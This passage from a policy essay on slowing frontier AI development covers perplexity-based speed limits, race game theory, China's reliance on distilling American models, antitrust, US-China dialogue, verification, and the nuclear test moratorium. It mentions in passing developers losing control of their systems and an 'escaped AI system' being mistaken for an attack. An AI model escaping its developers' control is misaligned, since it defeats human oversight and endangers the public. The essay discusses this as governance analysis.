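A comparable score could still miss much of what makes a model dangerous. Perplexity measures pretraining and leaves out later improvements, such as learning to reason in steps. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar scores, although OpenAI released them almost three years apart. A limit just below GPT-4's score would therefore have allowed nearly all of OpenAI's progress between 2023 and late 2025. This is probably a more serious weakness than the differences between companies, because better test procedures can't remove it.

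The score also does not predict which abilities will appear. Pachocki says nobody could have known beforehand that mathematical breakthroughs would come at a score of about 0.76. As models approach the unknown lowest possible score, smaller improvements will correspond to larger jumps in ability, so equal steps in the speed limit would not be equally safe.

Unlike a count of chips, perplexity reflects gains from better algorithms. For this reason, a METR employee quoted by thezvi, speaking personally, thought it a much better basis for pacing than computing power alone. It should also keep changing after models reach the maximum score on ordinary tests. Pachocki and Altman both want to use it together with other measurements, and using it alone would be reckless.

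### Who raises the limit

| Proposal | What it limits | What raises or ends the limit | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Koh and Sanguanmoo's cap | Scale of development or use | New evidence about the danger | A regulator |
| Gan's shares | How a company divides its computing power | The end of the dangerous period | A regulator |
| Anthropic's 14-day rule | Internal use of a new model for capability research | Time | Anthropic |
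| Amodei's 60 to 90 days | The same | Time, unless the agency extends it | A government agency, under a law |
| Amodei's capability thresholds | Training or deployment | Better safety and security | A government agency, with licensed testers |
| Altman and Brockman's thresholds | Ability relative to people | Better safeguards, and more capable people | AI companies, through shared standards |

Amodei and OpenAI agree on more than the table suggests. Both want companies to prove that their safeguards are adequate before passing certain levels of ability. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* also reports that Amodei welcomed the perplexity figures as a step towards a common measure. They differ mainly on who should judge the proof. Amodei wants a law, while Altman and Brockman rely on an agreement between companies and give governments no particular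 role. Altman and Brockman don't say who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the agreement.

Koh and Sanguanmoo's model is a reason to prefer Amodei's answer. Their cap works because it is set by a regulator who is less eager than the firm. In the invented example, a firm that bore a tenth of the harm would have set its own cap at 40 instead of 4. Several equally eager firms would not necessarily agree on a stricter cap than one would set alone, although each might restrain the others for its own reasons.

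But the model also assumes that the regulator's aims are sound. An American agency created in 2026 would have answered to a president who called the concerns about AI a hoax, and it might have set the limit as high as the companies wanted. Letting evaluators publish their findings would help under either arrangement, because outsiders could then see what evidence the decision-makers had when they raised the limit. Under a voluntary agreement, the companies would also need that evidence about one another. OpenAI says it now makes major safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals follow comparable standards.

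## Whether a slowdown survives competition

A company that can't see what its rivals are doing has to guess whether they will slow down when it does. If it slows down and they don't, it may lose customers, investors and its best researchers. Governments face the same problem, with military power at stake as well.

### Why each side may carry on

Suppose two AI developers each choose whether to slow down or continue. In this invented example, the first number in each cell is the outcome's value to developer A, and the second is its value to developer B.

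| | B slows down | B continues |
|---|---|---|
| A slows down | 8, 8 | 0, 10 |
| A continues | 10, 0 | 4, 4 |

A and B each get 8 if both slow down and 4 if both continue. But A does better by continuing, whatever B does. It gets 10 rather than 8 if B slows down, and 4 rather than 0 if B continues. B is in the same position, so both continue. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

Whether AI fits the table depends on how dangerous each developer thinks it is. Going ahead alone is worth 10 only if the developer survives to benefit from winning. If it expects to lose control of its own system, going ahead alone might be worth only 5, and it would prefer to slow down if it trusted the other to do the same. A developer that puts the risk at zero, as Jensen Huang does, sees nothing to gain from slowing down. When rivals disagree about the danger, the least worried one can keep the others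 racing.

A company that slows down alone falls further behind if its rivals have automated their research. Rodriguez explains that a company that pauses for a month today lets its rivals get about a month ahead. If a rival's AI could do all of its research, with thousands of copies working around the clock, the rival might gain several months in that time. An agreement to slow down may therefore be easier to reach before companies have fully automated their research.

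Verification would make cheating less attractive. Suppose both developers promise to slow down, and inspectors have a probability d of catching a developer that cheats. If they catch one, the other developer returns to full speed, and the cheater gets 4 instead of 10. Cheating therefore yields 10 − 6d on average, which is less than the 8 from keeping the promise if d is above one third. Inspectors could miss more than half of all violations and still deter cheating, but they would have to catch the rest before anyone took the irreversible step.

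A developer with a secure lead can slow down without an agreement. If A is so far ahead that B can't overtake it during the delay, slowing down while B continues might be worth 6 to A instead of 0, which is more than the 4 it would get from a race.

A legal duty changes the payoffs through penalties. If continuing costs a developer 5 in fines, slowing down is the better choice whatever the other developer does. But a law binds only the developers in its jurisdiction, and no American law yet limits the pace of development. Tam's *United States*, an overview of the rules for frontier AI, describes federal safeguards as mostly voluntary. California makes large developers publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents, and Illinois will require yearly independent audits from 2028.

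### How much China depends on American AI

Opponents of an American slowdown usually cite competition from China. According to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*, David Sacks put the American lead at six to nine months and concluded that "every month counts". On this view, a slowdown longer than the lead would let an authoritarian government build the most powerful AI first.

In December 2026 the newsletter ChinaTalk challenged this view. It estimated that Chinese laboratories were 6 to 7 months behind American ones, but would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't follow American work. If so, an American slowdown would slow China too.

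The estimate of the present gap comes mainly from Epoch AI, which found that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by about seven months on average. Epoch dates models by public release, but American companies often keep their best models internal for months. ChinaTalk suggests the true lead is about two months longer, but leaves this out of its headline figures.

The larger figure comes from the Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank in Washington, which estimates that the top American laboratories have about 16 times as much computing power as the Chinese ones. Based on how AI has improved with computing power in the past, that should produce a lead of about 13 months. IFP also estimates that Chinese developers recover about six and a half months of this lead through distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a better one. It based this estimate partly on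 experiments that DeepSeek published with its R1 model. The remaining gap is close to the one Epoch measured, which gives IFP's estimate some support, although the evidence on distillation is scarce.

ChinaTalk prefers the word "drafting", after the cyclist who saves energy by riding behind the leader. Followers can also buy training data more cheaply once it is a few months old, use methods others have already proved, and steal secrets. ChinaTalk therefore suggests China may gain somewhat more than six and a half months.

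Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* reports a separate, broadly similar estimate from Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft, who thinks the gap could almost double without distillation. But the article puts the present gap at three to six months, so the gap without distillation could be somewhat under 6 to 12 months.

### What a slowdown would do to the lead

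ChinaTalk considers two kinds of slowdown. One limits the inputs to AI research, such as computing power or the use of AI to automate the research. ChinaTalk concludes that the United States would then lose a sizeable part of its lead, but probably not all of it, because each further step in ability takes several times as much computing power as the last. A company that gives up half its computing power therefore loses much less than half its lead.

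If a 16-fold advantage in computing power is worth a lead of 13 months, each doubling is worth roughly 3.25 months. The table shows what the American lead would be if American laboratories gave up part of their computing power and Chinese laboratories kept all of theirs.

| Computing power given up | Remaining advantage | Lead without drafting | Lead if drafting recovers half of it | Lead if drafting always recovers 6.5 months |
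|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16 times | 13 months | 6.5 months | 6.5 months |
| Half | 8 times | 9.8 months | 4.9 months | 3.3 months |
| Three quarters | 4 times | 6.5 months | 3.3 months | None |

The fourth column is probably more realistic than the fifth, since a follower has less to copy when the leader is less far ahead. But nobody has tested this by slowing the leader down.

The other kind of slowdown delays releases. If American companies held back each model for an extra six months, Chinese developers would lose about six months of new models to learn from. ChinaTalk expects this to preserve the true gap between the two countries and perhaps widen it. American companies would lose some revenue, though not necessarily to Chinese competitors.

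This is good news for people who want more testing before release, but much less so for people worried about recursive self-improvement. As the analysis acknowledges, a release delay doesn't slow the growth of AI capabilities, because companies could still use the unreleased models for research.

The same figures can be used to estimate roughly how long the United States could wait without an agreement. If it stopped completely, Chinese developers might match its existing models within six or seven months by copying them. To pass those models, they would have to rely on their own progress, which would take 13 or 14 months. Slowing down over several years instead would give the same total delay. America's lead might therefore cover the first year, but not the second, of the "extra year or two" that Dario Amodei wants for safety work. It would cover less if Chinese developers could use what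 they had copied to advance faster than before.

### Doubts about the estimates

The advantage in computing power that matters may be smaller than 16-fold. The AI Futures Project's *why america wins* uses a national advantage of about fivefold, and explains that both countries divide their chips among many companies and purposes. By the same conversion, a fivefold advantage equals only about seven and a half months. In that case, drafting would explain very little of China's progress, and an American slowdown would do little to slow it.

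Chinese developers may also be more inventive than the estimate implies. VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) reports that Moonshot has denied that its Kimi K3 model's gains came from distillation and credits changes to the model's design. ChinaTalk argues, however, that laboratories with more chips can run more experiments, so there is little reason to expect those with fewer to find better methods faster. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* likewise finds no strong evidence that Chinese models use computing power more efficiently.

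A Chinese company could also decide to stop following American ones. ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, banned its AI division from distilling other companies' models. According to a Chinese report cited in AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap*, he reasoned that copying Claude could narrow the gap but would make it difficult to get ahead. If ByteDance learns to advance independently, an American slowdown will give it a chance to take the lead.

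China's dependence is already changing because of American policy. Anthropic says its new safeguards have cut the data that distillers collect by 90% to 99%, although it expects attackers to find ways around them. The safeguards hide a model's reasoning, but the code it writes and the actions it takes remain visible. ChinaTalk suggests that Chinese developers have copied most in programming, where they can check a copied answer by running it. The safeguards may therefore be weakest for programming, which is also the most dangerous skill to let others copy because it matters most for automating AI research.

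The United States has also restricted computing power. Since 19 November, its rules have covered overseas data centres that rent large amounts of advanced computing to Chinese companies. Mint's *America's new chip controls will hit China's AI industry hard* reports an IFP estimate that rented computing makes up nearly a quarter of China's supply and smuggled chips another fifth. By the conversion used above, losing all of it would set China back by about three months, before any drafting. Zhipu's next model is already late, and VOA cites a source who expects the gap between Moonshot's major releases to grow from six months to more than a year if it loses all its overseas computing.

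These restrictions give America time that it could use for safety, but they may also shorten that time. The Straits Times' *US chip restrictions cast shadow over Chinese AI labs* reports that the restrictions could speed up China's move to its own chips, which would then be hard to reverse. Paul Triolo, a consultant, told VOA that 2027 would be critical in showing whether those chips can sustain long training runs.

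A lead helps only if the country that has it is willing to use it to slow down. Zilan Qian, a researcher at the policy institute GovAI, asked people in Washington how far ahead of China America would have to be before it could slow down, and nobody had a clear answer. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, she argues that the fear of losing depends less on tests of AI models than on a general sense of China's strengths, some of which have little to do with frontier AI. If every lead seems too small, American politicians will always have a reason to get further ahead before slowing down. Anyone who supports chip controls as a way to make a slowdown possible should say beforehand what size of lead would be enough.

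### Agreement between companies

American companies could slow down together, but competition law makes this risky. The Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* warns that courts could treat a promise to slow down as an agreement to restrict output or innovation, and that existing exemptions for joint research give only partial protection.

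Within days of Amodei's essay in September, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google under the Sherman Act, alleging that the companies had agreed to slow AI. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the complaint relies on the companies' public statements. Amodei had written that coordinating on pace would need a waiver from antitrust law, and Sam Altman had said that OpenAI wouldn't wait for one.

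AI companies have since asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption, according to *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026). Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission, said that combining regulation with an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning that it would protect the leading companies from new rivals. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) goes further and calls the request a ruse.

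Several officials and lawyers think the companies don't need an antitrust exemption. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* quotes Jonathan Kanter, a former head of antitrust at the Justice Department, as saying the law doesn't prohibit legitimate safety work. Miller's *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* also describes more room for cooperation than the argument about an exemption suggests.

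They are probably right about sharing safety methods and warnings. In 2014 the government told companies that they could generally share technical information about cyberattacks, and officials could say the same about AI. But slowing down together requires competitors to coordinate on the pace of development or the timing of releases, and Mondaq notes that the 2014 precedent doesn't settle whether they may do that.

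A law that set the pace for everyone would avoid the problem, since companies would be obeying the government rather than an agreement with one another. Each company can also slow down on its own, as Anthropic and OpenAI did in the summer. But both have weakened their promises in case rivals don't follow, so such restraint may not last.

### Agreement between states

*U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the two countries agreed in September 2026 to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that the work had begun. *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, reported that the two countries are setting up a direct channel for warnings about serious AI incidents. Bessent also expected them to share methods for testing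 advanced models before release.

Trump and Xi Jinping met again on 19 November in Shenzhen, where Xi called for more coordination on AI safety and for AI to remain under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The next day, Bessent said the two presidents had agreed that people should always take part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). But no written statement from the meeting included this agreement (VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*). The presidents expect to meet again in December, in Miami.

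None of these steps limits how fast either country develops AI. Trump said during the same trip that he opposed "any form of globalist regulation". The chip rules give America time to slow down, but they also make an agreement harder to reach, since they came out three days before the Shenzhen meeting and China's government objected to them.

Even so, shared testing could help two governments agree on how dangerous a model is, which would make them less likely to keep racing because one of them underestimates the risk. A warning channel is more modest, but it could stop one country from mistaking an escaped AI system for a deliberate attack by the other.

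### What inspectors could check

Satellite images of a data centre's power supply give other governments a rough idea of how many chips it could run, but they can't show whether the chips are training a new model or answering customers' questions.

Checking how a developer trained a model requires cooperation. In 2023 the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips should save occasional snapshots of the model they were training. Inspectors could then repeat small parts of the training and check whether the results matched the developer's account. Prototypes of some inspection equipment exist. The Cognitive Revolution's *Nathan Goes to China #3* lists a compute verifier from Amodo Design as the closest existing technology to what its proposed auditors would need.

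Nvidia announced on 30 November that it had begun using technology that tracks the location of its chips. This could help inspectors find undeclared data centres, but only while developers use Nvidia's chips. If American restrictions push China towards Huawei's, the United States will lose some of its ability to monitor what China has.

The rule that cheating isn't worthwhile if inspectors catch more than a third of it would therefore apply mainly to large training runs. A treaty might also limit work on algorithms and the use of AI to direct research, but inspectors would probably miss much more cheating in those areas.

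### The nuclear test moratorium

In November 1958 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons, without inspections, while they negotiated a permanent ban. France wasn't part of the agreement and exploded its first bomb in February 1960.

The moratorium lasted almost three years. On 1 September 1961 the Soviet Union resumed testing, and within about ten weeks it had carried out more than 50 tests, including the largest nuclear explosion ever. The Soviet Union must have spent part of the pause preparing. The United States resumed underground testing two weeks after the first Soviet test. In 1962 the nuclear powers carried out 178 tests, more than in any other year.

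The treaty that followed in 1963 was narrower than the moratorium. It banned tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space, which other countries could usually detect from a distance. It allowed underground tests, which were harder to tell apart from earthquakes. The United States had wanted seven inspections a year on Soviet territory, but the Soviet Union would accept no more than three.

The three original members never returned to testing in the atmosphere, so radioactive fallout declined sharply. But they kept testing underground for decades, and about three quarters of all nuclear tests have been underground. France and China didn't sign, and China tested in the atmosphere until 1980.

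The nuclear testing moratorium collapsed before a lasting rule was agreed, though people sometimes cite it as a temporary pause that became permanent. The rule that lasted covered only what each side could check, and an agreement to limit large training runs might last for the same reason. Developers might then do as the nuclear powers did and put more effort into whatever the agreement allowed, such as better algorithms.

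### How a pause can go wrong

Bostrom warns that a badly implemented pause could do more harm than good and lists ways this could happen, most of which fall into five groups. The replies in the table come from one online critic who supports a pause.

| Problem | What could happen | The critic's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Bad timing | A pause comes too early, seems pointless, and makes people less willing to pause later | This might have been true in 2023 but is unlikely in 2026 |
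| Displacement | Work moves underground, into the military, or to less careful companies and countries, and some parties to a treaty cheat | A pause that allows this has failed, which doesn't make going faster any safer |
| Overhang | Computing power and algorithms improve during the pause, and developers use all the progress at once when it ends | A successful pause would stop that progress too |
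| Excessive enforcement | Governments build a powerful system of control that makes the world more totalitarian | Governments already control nuclear materials without this, and large data centres are no harder to control at present |
| A pause that never ends | A short moratorium turns into a permanent ban | A global pause should end when the world agrees to end it, not on a fixed date |

Bostrom also fears that a campaign for a pause might polarise opinion and lead companies to unite against safety researchers. The critic replies that this is already happening.

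The replies on displacement and overhang are true by definition, because they count a pause as real only if it works. A government has to decide before it knows whether the pause will work, and some failures would leave it worse off than if it had never tried. For example, if careful companies stopped and careless ones carried on, the careless ones would be more likely to build superintelligence first.

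A speed limit would be about as vulnerable to displacement as a pause, since companies outside it could still overtake those that obeyed. But it would give companies less reason to leave or cheat, because they could keep improving their models. Bad timing would also do less damage, because a limit that started too early could be loose at first, and a regulator could tighten it as evidence appeared without having to win a new argument about whether to stop.

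The size of an overhang depends on how long the limit lasts and how it ends. Suppose the computing power available for a training run would otherwise grow fourfold each year. After a two-year pause, developers could suddenly use 16 times as much. If algorithms also became three times as efficient each year, the effective increase would be 144-fold. A speed limit that let training runs double in size each year would leave only a fourfold gap in computing power after two years. In either case, the regulator could prevent a sudden jump by raising the cap gradually afterwards. The test moratorium had no provision for a gradual increase, and the Soviet Union went straight from no tests to more than 50.

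The critic's comparison with nuclear materials is fair only while dangerous training needs enormous data centres. Better algorithms would make both a ban and a speed limit harder to enforce, although a limit that rises over time might let officials ignore small computers for longer than a ban would.

A speed limit could also become permanent, but this would do less harm than a permanent ban. AI would still improve, and each time the cap was raised, people could see whether it had been too strict. The greater danger may be that a regulator under pressure from companies keeps raising the cap on schedule, even if safeguards are not ready.
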